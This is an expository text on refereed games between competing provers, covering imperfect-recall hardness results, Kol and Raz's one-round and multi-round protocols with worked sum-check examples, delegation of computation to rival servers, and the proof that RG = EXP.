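Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard in the size of the tree, so a different program is unlikely to solve the problem efficiently. A game based on 3-SAT shows why. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a particular truth value. The referee picks a random clause and asks the yes-prover for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The yes-prover forgets each question and answer before it hears the next, and the referee accepts if the answers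 satisfy the clause.

Since the yes-prover knows only the name of the current variable, a plan is an assignment of truth values to all the variables. The acceptance probability is the fraction of clauses the assignment satisfies. The no-prover has no moves, so mixing plans can't improve on the best one. The yes-prover can therefore win with certainty exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. The tree has only 15 nodes per clause, plus the root, so an algorithm that solved such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. If the yes-prover remembered the earlier questions and no two clauses had the same three variables, it could recognize the clause by the third question and choose its last answer to satisfy it.

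Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that the problem remains NP-hard with a single player and no chance moves, if the player randomizes each answer separately. In their game, the player must generate the random clause. It makes a series of left-or-right moves without knowing which move in the series it is making. Each pair of moves encodes a bit, with left-right standing for 0 and right-left for 1. If both moves in a pair are the same, the game ends with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the bits select the clause.

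With four clauses, the player needs two such pairs. If it goes left half the time, it reaches each clause with probability 1/16. An assignment that satisfies all four clauses then gives an average payoff of 1/4, and the player can average 1/4 only if such an assignment exists. A player who chose a complete plan in advance would always get 0, because it would make the same move every time the situation looked the same. A behaviour strategy therefore does better here than any mixed strategy, whereas in the earlier game with two matching bits, a forgetful prover did better with a mixed strategy than with any behaviour strategy.

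Optimal probabilities can even be irrational. Hansen and colleagues describe a player who moves left or right three times without knowing which move it is making. The player loses 2 if it goes left every time, loses 1 if it goes right every time, and otherwise gets 0. If it goes left with probability p, its average payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, which is largest when p = √2 − 1. A linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational optimal solution, so no such program could have this strategy as its only optimum.

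Games like this can encode arbitrary polynomials. In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) proved that deciding whether a single forgetful player can achieve a payoff of at least 0 is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The polynomial problem is NP-hard and in PSPACE. If the player never meets the same information set twice in one play, the game problem is NP-complete.

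Gimbert and his co-authors started from the card game bridge, in which two partners share a goal but can't freely tell each other what they hold. One can treat the partners as a single player who forgets one hand before playing the other. Games with a forgetful player can therefore be as hard to solve as games with teams whose members can't freely share information, which are NEXP-complete when they have polynomial length.

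## Secret evaluation points: a one-round protocol

Linear programming shows that a referee who questions the provers privately can't decide problems outside EXP, but it doesn't provide a protocol for deciding hard problems. *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) proves that a referee can decide every problem in PSPACE by asking each prover a single question. Feige's *Selected other publications* describes the paper as giving procedures by which a referee who hears conflicting advice from two experts can reject one of them.

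Kol and Raz built on this work with a one-round protocol for checking the output of a huge circuit. The referee uses its private coins to choose points and asks both provers about the computation at those points. Neither prover knows at which point the referee will compare their answers.

### Testing a polynomial at a secret point

Suppose a prover has to send the referee a particular polynomial P of degree at most 10 over the field of integers modulo 101. If the prover sends a different polynomial of degree at most 10, the difference between the two has at most 10 roots, so they agree on at most 10 of the 101 points. A referee who knows the true value of P at a secret random point r will therefore catch the lie with probability at least 91/101, or about 90%.

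If the prover knows r, it can pass the test by sending P(t) + (t − r), which is wrong everywhere except at r.

In the single-prover sum-check protocol, the referee keeps r secret by drawing it only after the prover has sent its polynomial, which requires a round for every variable. In a one-round game, the referee must send all its questions before it reads any answers, but it can hide r from one prover by telling only the other. It could ask the yes-prover for the whole polynomial and the no-prover for the value at r.

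If the provers' answers conflict, one of them has lied, but the referee doesn't know which. To find out, it needs a value it can trust, and it can compute such a value only from the input. The protocol therefore connects the disputed claim to the input by a chain of comparisons at secret points.

### Low-degree extensions

A computation produces tables of 0s and 1s. Two tables with a million entries may differ in only one entry, and a referee who compared a single random entry would almost certainly miss the difference. The low-degree extension turns each table into a polynomial, and the polynomials of two different tables differ at almost every point.

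Let H be the set of numbers from 0 to h − 1, and label each entry of the table with m numbers from H. The low-degree extension is the only polynomial in m variables that has degree at most h − 1 in each variable and equals the table at every label. For example, take h = 2 and m = 2 and the table

x(0,0) = 1, x(0,1) = 0, x(1,0) = 1, x(1,1) = 1.

Its extension is

1·(1 − a)(1 − b) + 0·(1 − a)b + 1·a(1 − b) + 1·ab = 1 − b + ab.

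Each entry has a weight that equals 1 at that entry's label and 0 at the other labels. For example, the entry at (1,0) has weight a(1 − b). The extension's value at any point (a, b) is the weighted sum of the entries, and the weights depend only on the point.

If the 0 in the table becomes a 1, the extension becomes the constant 1. The two extensions differ by (1 − a)b, which is zero only when a = 1 or b = 0. Modulo 101, this happens at 201 of the 10,201 points, so a random point reveals the changed entry about 98% of the time. In general, by the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree D over a field of size p agree on at most a fraction D/p of all points.

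For a circuit with s wires, Kol and Raz set h to log₂ s, rounded up, and m to the smallest number for which hᵐ is at least s. Their field has at least 12mh³ elements. With about a million wires (s = 2²⁰), h is 20, m is 5 and the field has about 480,000 elements. The referee can specify any point of the extension with five field elements.

### Sum-check in a single round

A small example shows how the referee can run the sum-check protocol in one round. The formula (x₁ or x₂) has 3 satisfying assignments, but the yes-prover again claims that it has 4. As before, F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ represents the formula. The partial sum G(x₁) = F(x₁, 0) + F(x₁, 1) equals x₁ + 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

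The referee prepares four questions, each of which is a curve or a line. A curve gives a point for every value of a parameter t, and a line is a curve of degree 1.

1. It draws a random curve C₁ of degree 2 with C₁(0) = 0 and C₁(1) = 1, say C₁(t) = 3t² − 2t. It also draws a secret parameter, 4, and computes C₁(4) = 40.
2. It draws a random line that starts at 40, say D₁(t) = 40 + 7t, and a secret parameter, 5. This gives D₁(5) = 75.
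3. It draws a random curve C₂ with C₂(0) = (75, 0) and C₂(1) = (75, 1), say C₂(t) = (75 + 2t² − 2t, t²), and a secret parameter, 3. This gives C₂(3) = (87, 9).
4. It draws a random line that starts at (87, 9), say D₂(t) = (87 + 3t, 9 + 2t), and a secret parameter, 6. This gives D₂(6) = (4, 21).

The referee sends the two curves to the yes-prover and the two lines to the no-prover, and asks for the values of G along C₁ and D₁ and of F along C₂ and D₂.

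| Prover | Question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-prover | C₁ | T₁(t) = 3t² − 2t + 1 |
| No-prover | D₁ | Q₁(t) = 41 + 7t |
| Yes-prover | C₂ | T₂(t) = 75 − 2t + 29t² + 2t³ − 2t⁴ |
| No-prover | D₂ | Q₂(t) = 20 + 6t − 6t² |

The referee checks the replies from the bottom of the table upwards.

- It computes F(4, 21) = 42 itself and checks that Q₂(6) is 42.
- It checks that T₂(3) equals Q₂(0), which is 20.
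- It adds T₂(0) = 75 and T₂(1) = 1 to get G(75) = 76, and checks that Q₁(5) is 76.
- It checks that T₁(4) equals Q₁(0), which is 41.
- It adds T₁(0) = 1 and T₁(1) = 2, and the total is the number of satisfying assignments, 3.

Whenever a check fails, the referee rules against the prover whose reply it was checking.

To support its claim of 4, the yes-prover needs a polynomial with T₁(0) + T₁(1) = 4. It might send 3t² − t + 1, but its value at t = 4 is 45 instead of 41, so the referee rules against the yes-prover. Any false reply of degree at most 2 agrees with the true one on at most 2 of the 99 parameters the referee could have drawn, so the lie goes undetected with probability at most 2/99.

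The yes-prover could instead try to frame the no-prover by sending a false T₂ with T₂(0) + T₂(1) = 77, which would make the no-prover's honest value Q₁(5) = 76 look wrong. But the referee tests T₂ at the secret parameter 3 before using it against the no-prover. This order ensures that the referee relies only on values that have already passed a test.

### From a sum to a circuit

The full protocol applies this to a circuit of depth d whose gates have at most two inputs. Kol and Raz number the layers from 0 at the output to d at the input, and pad each layer to exactly hᵐ gates with gates that always output 1. Vᵢ denotes the low-degree extension of the table of gate values in layer i. The goal is then to find the value of V₀ at the label of the output gate.

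Every gate's value is a sum of products of two values from the layer below. An AND gate with inputs a and b gives ab, an OR gate gives a·1 + b·1 − ab, and a NOT gate gives 1·1 − a·1, where the 1s come from the padding. Since the extension is a weighted sum of the gate values, it follows that

Vᵢ(z) = Σ Bᵢ(z, w₀, w₁) · Vᵢ₊₁(w₀) · Vᵢ₊₁(w₁),

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels w₀, w₁ in layer i + 1. The polynomial Bᵢ describes how the gates are wired and doesn't depend on the circuit's input.

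This sum has h²ᵐ terms, or about 10¹³ in the example with a million wires. The sum-check protocol reduces it to a single term by fixing the 2m coordinates of w₀ and w₁ one at a time. Let Φₖ(z, x₁, …, xₖ) be the sum that remains after fixing the first k coordinates to x₁, …, xₖ. Then Φ₀(z) is Vᵢ(z), and Φ₂ₘ is a single term, which the referee can compute if it knows Vᵢ₊₁ at two points.

The referee draws a curve through both points and asks the yes-prover for Vᵢ₊₁ along the whole curve. It then tests the reply at one random point, so only one point passes to the next layer. Without this step, the number of points would double at every layer, reaching 2¹⁰⁰ at the input after 100 layers. Kol and Raz took this layer-by-layer reduction from a 2008 single-prover protocol by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum.

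### The questions and the replies

The referee prepares all its questions in advance, from the output layer down. At the output, the curve Z₀ and the point z₀ are both just the label of the output gate. For each layer i above the input, the referee does the following:

1. For each k from 1 to 2m, it takes the point aₖ₋₁ that it chose at the previous step (for k = 1 there are no coordinates yet). It draws a random curve Cₖ of degree h that passes through (aₖ₋₁, 0), (aₖ₋₁, 1), …, (aₖ₋₁, h − 1) at the parameters 0 to h − 1.
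2. It picks a secret parameter γₖ outside H and draws a random line Dₖ that starts at Cₖ(γₖ). It then picks a secret parameter δₖ other than 0, and Dₖ(δₖ) becomes aₖ.
3. After 2m steps, it splits the last point into w₀ and w₁. It draws a random curve Zᵢ₊₁ of degree 2 with Zᵢ₊₁(0) = w₀ and Zᵢ₊₁(1) = w₁. It then picks a secret parameter ζᵢ₊₁ other than 0 and 1, and zᵢ₊₁ is the point Zᵢ₊₁(ζᵢ₊₁).

The yes-prover receives the curves and the no-prover receives the points zᵢ and the lines.

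| Prover | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-prover | curve Zᵢ | Uᵢ(r) = Vᵢ(Zᵢ(r)) |
| Yes-prover | curves Zᵢ and Cₖ | Tₖ(r, t) = Φₖ(Zᵢ(r), Cₖ(t)) |
| No-prover | point zᵢ and line Dₖ | Qₖ(t) = Φₖ(zᵢ, Dₖ(t)) |

Tₖ has two parameters because the yes-prover doesn't know which point of Zᵢ the sum is about and must answer for all of them. The no-prover knows the point zᵢ but doesn't know which point of Dₖ the referee will use. There is also a line D₀ with no coordinates, and its reply Q₀ is a single number, the value of Vᵢ(zᵢ).

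### The order of the checks

The referee starts at the input, where it computes V_d(z_d) itself. It then works up through the layers. When it reaches layer i, it already has a value v for Vᵢ₊₁(zᵢ₊₁), and it makes these checks:

1. Uᵢ₊₁(ζᵢ₊₁) must equal v, or the yes-prover loses.
2. Q₂ₘ(δ₂ₘ) must equal Bᵢ(zᵢ, w₀, w₁) · Uᵢ₊₁(0) · Uᵢ₊₁(1), or the no-prover loses.
3. T₂ₘ(ζᵢ, γ₂ₘ) must equal Q₂ₘ(0), or the yes-prover loses.
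4. Q₂ₘ₋₁(δ₂ₘ₋₁) must equal the sum of T₂ₘ(ζᵢ, α) over all α in H, or the no-prover loses.

The referee repeats the last two checks for each smaller k until it has checked Q₀. The value of Q₀ is Vᵢ(zᵢ), which it carries up to the next layer. At the top, this value is the output of the circuit, and the referee accepts if it is 1.

If every reply is correct, every check passes and the referee gets the right output. Now suppose one prover lies, and consider the first false reply that the referee reaches. Everything it has relied on up to then is true, so it is comparing the false polynomial with the correct value at a random parameter. The polynomials have total degree below 6mh², and the referee draws each parameter from more than half of the field. The chance that the false reply passes is therefore less than

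6mh² / (12mh³/2) = 1/h ≤ 1/log₂ s.

With a million wires, this is 12,000/240,000, or 1/20.

The risk of a wrong verdict does not grow with the number of checks, even if there are thousands. If the referee catches the first false reply, it stops and rules against the liar. It can reach a wrong verdict only if that first false reply passes its test, no matter how many other lies the liar tells.

### Why the provers can't find the test points

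The yes-prover sees every curve, and the curves depend on one another through the no-prover's lines. In the small example, reading 75 off the curve C₂ doesn't help the yes-prover guess that the secret parameter is 4, even though 75 lies on a line that starts at C₁(4). If the parameter had been 10, the line could have been 78 + 60t, which starts at C₁(10) = 78 and also reaches 75 at t = 5. For every possible parameter, exactly one line leads to 75, and the referee was equally likely to draw any of these lines.

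The no-prover's view is similar. It sees the line D₁ and the start of D₂, the point (87, 9), and wants to know which point of D₁ the referee used. For every point a on D₁, exactly one curve of the right kind passes through (a, 0), (a, 1) and, at the parameter 3, (87, 9). All these curves were equally likely, so the no-prover learns nothing from (87, 9) about which a the referee used.

Kol and Raz prove the same for the whole protocol. When a random line has a fixed start, its point at any other given parameter is uniformly random. The same is true of a random curve Cₖ of degree h that must pass through h given points, at any parameter outside H, because one free choice remains for each coordinate. Each random line or curve therefore hides the previous secret parameter from the prover that will be tested there.

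The argument about the first false reply considers only cases in which a particular reply is the first false one. This condition doesn't make some secret parameters likelier than others. The other prover is honest, so all of its replies are correct. Whether a given reply is the first false one therefore depends only on what the liar received and on the liar's own coins, and the secret parameter is independent of both.

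The protocol needs private channels even though the referee's coins are secret. If the yes-prover could read the no-prover's questions, it could find where the line Dₖ starts on its own curve Cₖ and solve for the parameter γₖ. It would then know where the referee was going to test Tₖ, and could send a polynomial that was correct there and false elsewhere.

### The cost

For each layer, the referee sends the provers about 2m curves and 2m lines and gets a polynomial in reply to each. In the circuit with a million wires, this gives 10 polynomials Tₖ, 11 polynomials Qₖ and one Uᵢ₊₁ per layer. Here h and m, the length of a field element and the degrees are all polylog(s), meaning at most a fixed power of log s. Kol and Raz's one-round protocol therefore exchanges d · polylog(s) bits, with error at most 1/log s. The single-prover protocol of 2008 also exchanges d · polylog(s) bits, but over d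 · polylog(s) rounds.

The protocol's complexity depends on the circuit's size only through its logarithm, so the circuit can be exponentially large. The complexity depends directly on the circuit's depth, though using more rounds can reduce the depth's contribution.

### PSPACE in one round

Any problem in PSPACE has a circuit of exponential size and only polynomial depth. For the earlier machine with at most 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, the bottom of the circuit computes a table showing, for every pair of configurations, whether the machine can get from the first to the second in at most one step on the input x. The next stage computes the same for at most two steps. For each pair, it tries every configuration as a midpoint, checks in the first table that the machine can get from the first configuration to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the second, and takes the OR of the results. Each further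 stage doubles the number of steps, so a hundred stages cover the 2¹⁰⁰ steps that the machine may need.

In the open game for the same machine, the yes-prover named one midpoint at a time. The circuit computes the answer for every midpoint at once, which makes it enormous but not deep. Each stage has one layer of AND gates and 100 layers of OR gates, because combining 2¹⁰⁰ results with two-input gates takes 100 layers. The whole circuit has about 10,100 layers and 2³⁰⁹ wires.

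For a circuit of this size, Kol and Raz's formulas give h = 309, m = 38, and a field whose elements take about 34 bits each. The referee's questions consist of points with at most 76 coordinates and curves of degree at most 309 through such points. The circuit has too many gate values to write down, but a computer could easily store the questions and answers for all 10,100 layers. The error is at most 1/309.

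A machine with S bits of memory gives a circuit of depth d proportional to S² and size s = 2^O(S). When S is polynomial in n, so are d, log s and the message length.

The referee must also run in polynomial time. At the input layer, it needs the extension of a table with exponentially many entries, of which only the first n come from x and the rest are 1s. The extension of a table of 1s is the constant 1, so the referee can start from 1 and subtract the weights of the at most n positions where x has a 0.

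The wiring polynomials Bᵢ are harder to evaluate, because computing one from its definition means adding up exponentially many terms. Kol and Raz use a lemma from Rothblum's 2009 doctoral thesis, which shows that every problem solvable with log s bits of memory has a suitable circuit. This circuit has size polynomial in s and depth polylog(s), and each of its wiring polynomials can be computed by a circuit of size polylog(s). If log s is polynomial in n, this covers all of PSPACE, and the referee can evaluate every Bᵢ in polynomial time.

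An honest yes-prover therefore makes the referee accept a true input with probability at least 1 − 1/log s, whatever the no-prover does. On a false input, an honest no-prover keeps the probability of acceptance at or below 1/log s. For all but the smallest inputs, this more than satisfies the bounded-error rule, so one-round refereed games can decide every problem in PSPACE. With bounded error, they can't decide any others. The construction doesn't extend to EXP because circuits for problems in EXP may have exponential depth, which would make the messages exponentially long.

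Kol and Raz's version differs from Feige and Kilian's original in its error and in how much work the honest provers do. Kol and Raz describe the original protocol's error as negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c, while the error of their own protocol is 1/log s. A larger field would lower this error. With 2ⁿ times as many elements, each number takes only n more bits, and the chance that a false polynomial passes a test falls by a factor of about 2ⁿ. Kol and Raz also note that, for a problem that needs log s bits of memory, Feige and Kilian's provers may need more than polynomial time in s, while their own provers run in time polynomial in s. This doesn't affect the theorem about PSPACE, which allows the provers unlimited power, but it matters if the provers are real computers.

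### Delegating a computation to rival servers

Kol and Raz had a practical use in mind, in which a client with little computing power sends a large computation to two competing cloud companies. If both return the same answer, the client accepts it, assuming that at least one company is honest. If they disagree, the client uses the protocol to find out which one is right.

The protocol is worthwhile only if the client does much less work than the computation itself requires. The client can evaluate the extension of the input at one point in n · polylog(n) time, but evaluating the wiring polynomials may take time polynomial in s. Kol and Raz get around this for circuits that can be described by an algorithm with memory proportional to log s, by having the servers compute Bᵢ(zᵢ, w₀, w₁) as well.

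Sending both provers the point (zᵢ, w₀, w₁) would reveal the client's secret parameters. Instead, the yes-prover, which knows w₀ and w₁ and has a curve through zᵢ, returns the values of Bᵢ along that curve. The no-prover, which knows zᵢ and has a line through (w₀, w₁), returns the values of Bᵢ along that line. The client compares the two replies at its secret parameters, and if they agree, the value is right.

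If the servers disagree, the client has to settle a new dispute about the value of Bᵢ. Computing that value takes very little memory, so the one-round protocol for PSPACE can settle the dispute, but the client has already sent its questions. Kol and Raz therefore have the client send questions in advance for every dispute that could arise. The client draws a separate pair of questions for each layer, each point that could be in dispute and each pair of values the servers might claim. There are only d · polylog(s) combinations, and the client later uses the answers for at most one of them. The extra questions don't help a dishonest server, because it could have generated questions with the same distribution itself. The client's running time drops to d · polylog(s), and the error at most doubles.

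In *Two protocols for delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012) independently found a similar one-round protocol for two or more servers. The client gets the right answer with high probability as long as one server is honest, however much computing power the others have. They point out that, by contrast, all known one-round protocols with a single server and short messages are only computationally sound, so a server with enough computing power could cheat.

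The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also describes Quin, a prototype that lets a client delegate ordinary Windows programs. In the paper's tests on live cloud servers, Quin was efficient for both the client and the servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach from checking a computation to judging the quality of models that the client can only query. The client again consults two competing provers, one of them honest, who may have more computing power, know the models or have access to the correct answers. With their help, it can assess the models much more accurately and with much less work than it could alone.

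### A link to circuit lower bounds

The one-round protocol also translates questions about circuits into questions about communication. Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson proposed a model in which two players, Alice and Bob, each hold half of an input. Two competing provers know both halves and argue about the value of a function f on the whole input. Alice and Bob can act as the referee together because the extension of the input at any point is a weighted sum. Bob adds up the terms for his half and sends Alice the result, a single field element.

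If f has a circuit of size s and depth d, Kol and Raz's protocol lets Alice and Bob find its value in one round with d · polylog(s) bits. So proving that every one-round protocol for f needs more bits than this would also prove that f has no such circuit. In particular, proving that no fixed power of log n bounds the one-round communication would show that f lies outside NC, the class of problems with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. Kol and Raz find the one-round case especially appealing because it reduces a statement about all small circuits to a fairly simple combinatorial one.

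## Adding rounds: how private questioning reaches EXP

In the one-round protocol, the referee asks the provers about every layer of a circuit, so the messages grow in proportion to the circuit's depth, which can be exponential for problems in EXP. With more rounds, the referee can find a short stretch of layers in which one prover must have lied, and then run the one-round protocol on that stretch alone. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that polynomially many rounds are enough to decide every problem in EXP with bounded error.

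### A circuit as deep as the running time

Suppose a machine decides a problem in T steps. A table of its computation has a row for each step and a column for each memory cell the machine can reach, which is at most about T cells. Each entry records the symbol in the cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. An entry depends only on the entries for the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous row, so a small fixed group of gates can compute it. Connecting these groups row by row gives a circuit with depth proportional to T and size proportional to T².

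For a problem in EXP, T can be 2^p(n) for some polynomial p. The examples below use a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ layers and 2²⁰⁰ wires, which is enough for a machine that runs for somewhat fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

The method that kept the PSPACE circuit shallow doesn't help here, because it requires a table of all pairs of configurations. A machine with 2¹⁰⁰ memory cells has at least 2^(2¹⁰⁰) configurations, so the table would be doubly exponential in size. The halving game for open transcripts fails too, because the yes-prover would have to name the configuration halfway through the computation, and that configuration could be 2¹⁰⁰ symbols long.

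Kol and Raz's multi-round protocol also narrows the dispute step by step, but nobody has to write out a whole layer. The referee compares the provers' claims about a layer at one secret point of its low-degree extension.

### Narrowing the dispute

As before, layer 0 is the output, layer d is the input, and Vᵢ is the low-degree extension of the gate values in layer i. To ask about layer i, the referee sends the yes-prover a curve Zᵢ and the no-prover only the point zᵢ = Zᵢ(ζᵢ), where ζᵢ is a secret parameter. The yes-prover returns a polynomial Uᵢ for the values of Vᵢ along the curve, and the no-prover returns a number uᵢ for Vᵢ(zᵢ).

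The provers agree at layer i if Uᵢ(ζᵢ) = uᵢ. Since one of them is honest, any value they agree on is correct.

For a protocol with r rounds, let k be twice d^(1/r), with d^(1/r) rounded up to a whole number. The referee proceeds as follows:

1. In the first round, it asks about k layers spread evenly through the circuit, including the input and the output. The provers disagree at the output, because one claims that the circuit outputs 1 and the other that it outputs 0.
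2. If they also disagree at the input, the referee computes V_d(z_d) from x and rules against the prover whose value is wrong.
3. Otherwise, somewhere between input and output there are two neighbouring layers in its list, i′ and i″, such that the provers agree at i′, which is nearer the input, and disagree at i″. In the next round, the referee asks about k layers between these two.
4. After r − 1 rounds of searching, i′ and i″ are at most k layers apart. In the last round, the referee runs the one-round protocol on the layers between them, with i′ as the input and i″ as the output.

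In the last round, the referee starts from the value the provers agreed on at i′, so it doesn't need to compute anything from x. It works up to a value for V_i″(z_i″), unless a failed check has already exposed the liar. If the result equals the no-prover's claim u_i″, the no-prover wins. Otherwise, the yes-prover wins.

For a circuit with 950 layers of gates and a game with three rounds, k is 20, because the cube root of 950 is a little under 10. The referee first asks about layers 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 950. Suppose the provers agree from layer 950 down to layer 650 and disagree at layer 600. In the second round, the referee asks about 20 layers between 600 and 650, spaced two or three apart, and finds that the provers agree at 638 and disagree at 636. It then runs the one-round protocol on the stretch from 638 to 636. In all, it asks about just over 40 layers instead of more than 900.

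A lying prover can't make the search fail by answering inconsistently. The provers agree at one end of the range and disagree at the other, so whatever the liar answers in between, some neighbouring pair has agreement on one side and disagreement on the other.

### What must stay secret between rounds

In the last round, the referee uses U_i′(0) and U_i′(1) as well as the agreed value at i′, because at parameters 0 and 1 the curve Z_i′ passes through the two points the referee needs for the layer above. If the yes-prover could send a polynomial that was correct at ζ_i′ but false at 0 and 1, the referee would treat layer i′ as settled and then calculate with false numbers.

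The yes-prover can't do this reliably because it doesn't know ζ_i′. For the circuit with 2²⁰⁰ wires, Kol and Raz's formulas give h = 200, m = 27 and a field of about 2.6 billion elements. Each Uᵢ has degree at most 10,746, so a false one matches the true polynomial at no more than 10,746 parameters. The chance that ζᵢ is one of them is at most about 1 in 240,000.

The yes-prover could send false polynomials for many layers at once, hoping that one passes. The referee can guard against this by always choosing the disagreement nearest the input. Every polynomial on the input side of the first false one is true, so if the first false polynomial fails its comparison, the search stops there and i′ has a true polynomial. The yes-prover therefore gets only one chance in each round, and its total chance of success over 19 rounds of searching is less than 1 in 12,000.

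The referee's next questions reveal where the provers disagreed. A yes-prover who sent a false Uᵢ may learn from them that Uᵢ didn't match the truth at ζᵢ, but this rules out at most 10,746 of the 2.6 billion possible parameters. The referee draws fresh parameters for layers it hasn't asked about yet.

Each curve Z_i′ also comes at the end of a chain of curves and lines from the layer above it, as in the one-round protocol. The referee draws this chain together with Z_i′ but withholds it until the last round, and sends it only if the search ends there.

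#### If the provers see each other's questions

As in the one-round protocol, a yes-prover that could read the no-prover's questions could work out the referee's secret parameters. Knowing ζᵢ, it could send a polynomial with the correct value at ζᵢ but false values at 0 and 1. In the last round, the no-prover's honest reply would conflict with these false values, and the referee would rule against the no-prover.

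The no-prover could cheat in a similar way if it saw the yes-prover's next curve. In the last round, the referee sends the no-prover a line and tests its reply at a secret parameter on that line. The two halves of the point at that parameter are the points through which the yes-prover's next curve passes at 0 and 1. A no-prover who saw the curve could join the halves, find the point on its line and send a polynomial that was correct only there. The referee would accept this polynomial and use another of its values to convict the honest yes-prover.

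If both provers can read every message, the game is in PSPACE, because a polynomial-space machine can decide it by counting coin strings. No such game could replace this protocol unless PSPACE equals EXP.

### Trading rounds for message length

Kol and Raz prove that for any r from 1 to log₂ d, the protocol exchanges

d^(1/r) · polylog(s)

bits in r rounds. The first factor comes from the number of layers in each round, and the second from the cost of asking about one layer. The number of rounds is at most log₂ d, so the polylogarithmic factor absorbs it.

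For a circuit with depth 2¹⁰⁰, the first factor falls quickly as the number of rounds increases:

| Rounds r | Factor d^(1/r) | Layers in each search round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | no search |
| 2 | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵ | 2⁵¹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 32 | 64 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |

With 20 rounds, each search round shrinks the range by a factor of at least 32. After 19 such rounds, at most 64 of the 2¹⁰⁰ layers remain.

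The search requires little communication. The yes-prover returns up to 10,747 coefficients for each layer, at 32 bits each, so its replies for 64 layers take less than 3 megabytes. The no-prover returns one number for each layer, or 256 bytes in all. The replies in the last round are much longer, since many of the polynomials in them have two parameters, but their length is still polynomial in log s.

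The referee needs a number of rounds proportional to log d / log log s to bring the total down to polylog(s) bits. In the example, 14 rounds reduce the first factor to about 141, which is less than log₂ s. The single-prover protocol of 2008 would need more than 2¹⁰⁰ rounds.

#### Why a constant number of rounds is not enough

Suppose r stays fixed while the input grows. A polynomial-time referee can handle the factor d^(1/r) only if it is at most nᶜ for some constant c, so the depth d can be at most n^(cr). With five rounds and a factor of n³, for example, the circuit can have depth n¹⁵. This is deeper than a single round allows, but still polynomial in n.

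A machine with polynomial memory can evaluate an exponentially large circuit of polynomial depth if it can look up how the gates are connected. It uses depth-first search, storing one path from the output towards the input. Such circuits therefore decide only problems in PSPACE, so for any constant number of rounds, this method gives nothing beyond PSPACE.

For a circuit of depth 2ⁿ, five rounds leave a factor of 2^(n/5), which is 2²⁰⁰ when n is 1,000. Using n rounds reduces the factor to 2.

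This is a limit of this protocol. Other protocols might do better, since the power of games with a constant number of rounds, two or more, is still an open question.

### RG = EXP

An exponential-time computation has a circuit whose depth d and size s are at most 2^q(n), for some polynomial q. With r = log₂ d rounds, the factor d^(1/r) is 2. Since log d and log s are polynomial in n, so are the number of rounds and the total length of the messages.

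The referee's own work must also be polynomial, and there are two obstacles. The first is that drawing curves and points for all 2¹⁰⁰ layers in advance would take exponential time. Kol and Raz avoid this by drawing each layer's questions only when the referee needs them. This works because the questions for different layers are independent, and the referee uses at most about r · k layers.

The other obstacle is that the referee can't always quickly evaluate the polynomials that describe how the gates are connected. The circuit for a machine's table is regular enough for an algorithm with memory proportional to log s to describe it. The referee can therefore leave these evaluations to the provers, as the client did with the rival servers. The error is then at most 2/log s, which is below 1/3 once s is greater than 64.

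Every problem in EXP is therefore in RG. The linear program of exponential size shows that every problem in RG is in EXP, so the two classes are equal:

RG = EXP.

Gutoski describes this result as the counterpart, for competing provers, of the theorem that IP = PSPACE. It also showed that, with polynomially many rounds, the bounded-error model is as powerful as the exact one when both provers have perfect recall. Feigenbaum recounts that the 1995 paper by Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had left this question open.

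The equality makes it possible to replace one refereed game with another. Suppose we want to decide whether a game with private channels and polynomially many rounds has value at least 1/2. The value might be 1/2 on one input and 1/2 − 2⁻ⁿ on another. A computer can still solve the game exactly in exponential time, and this computation can be expressed as a circuit. If the provers argue about the circuit's output instead of playing the original game, the referee reaches the right verdict with probability close to 1 on both inputs.

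#### With an oracle

Complexity theorists often test a theorem by giving every machine in it the same oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers questions about some fixed set in a single step. A theorem relativizes if it remains true for every oracle. Proofs that only involve running other machines and observing the results usually relativize.

The containment of RG in EXP relativizes. The algorithm runs the referee on every combination of coins and answers, passes the referee's queries to the oracle, and solves a linear program as before.

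The equality RG = EXP also relativizes, as long as the exponential-time machine makes only oracle queries of polynomial length. Without this limit, the machine could make exponentially long queries, which the referee couldn't write down. This result may be surprising because the proof of EXP ⊆ RG uses algebra. Gutoski and Watrous trace Feige and Kilian's proof to the algebraic techniques behind IP = PSPACE, a theorem that fails for some oracles.

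The two theorems differ in what they turn into polynomials. The proof that IP = PSPACE translates a logical formula into a polynomial and evaluates it at points other than 0 and 1. An oracle's answers are defined only for strings of 0s and 1s, so a formula that includes them can't be evaluated at other points. Feige and Kilian take the low-degree extension of the computation's table but don't translate the machine's rules into polynomials.

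### What the honest provers have to do

An honest prover answers every question with the true values of the polynomials. This rule involves no coin tosses, so the prover doesn't need a mixed strategy and could even publish its complete plan before the game. In the matching game, a prover who did this would lose every time. Here the liar gains nothing from the plan, since it already knows the true answers and lacks only the secret parameters, which depend only on the referee's coins.

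Since RG = EXP, every problem that refereed games can decide has a game in which the honest prover follows a fixed plan, even if the original game for that problem requires both provers to randomize. The provers in the new game may have to compute the original game's solution, including its mixed strategies, but they do so deterministically.

This calculation takes Kol and Raz's honest provers time polynomial in s, which is exponential in n for problems in EXP. Running the original machine for 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second. The provers must also compute the extension of a layer at a given point, which means adding up a weighted value for every gate in the layer.

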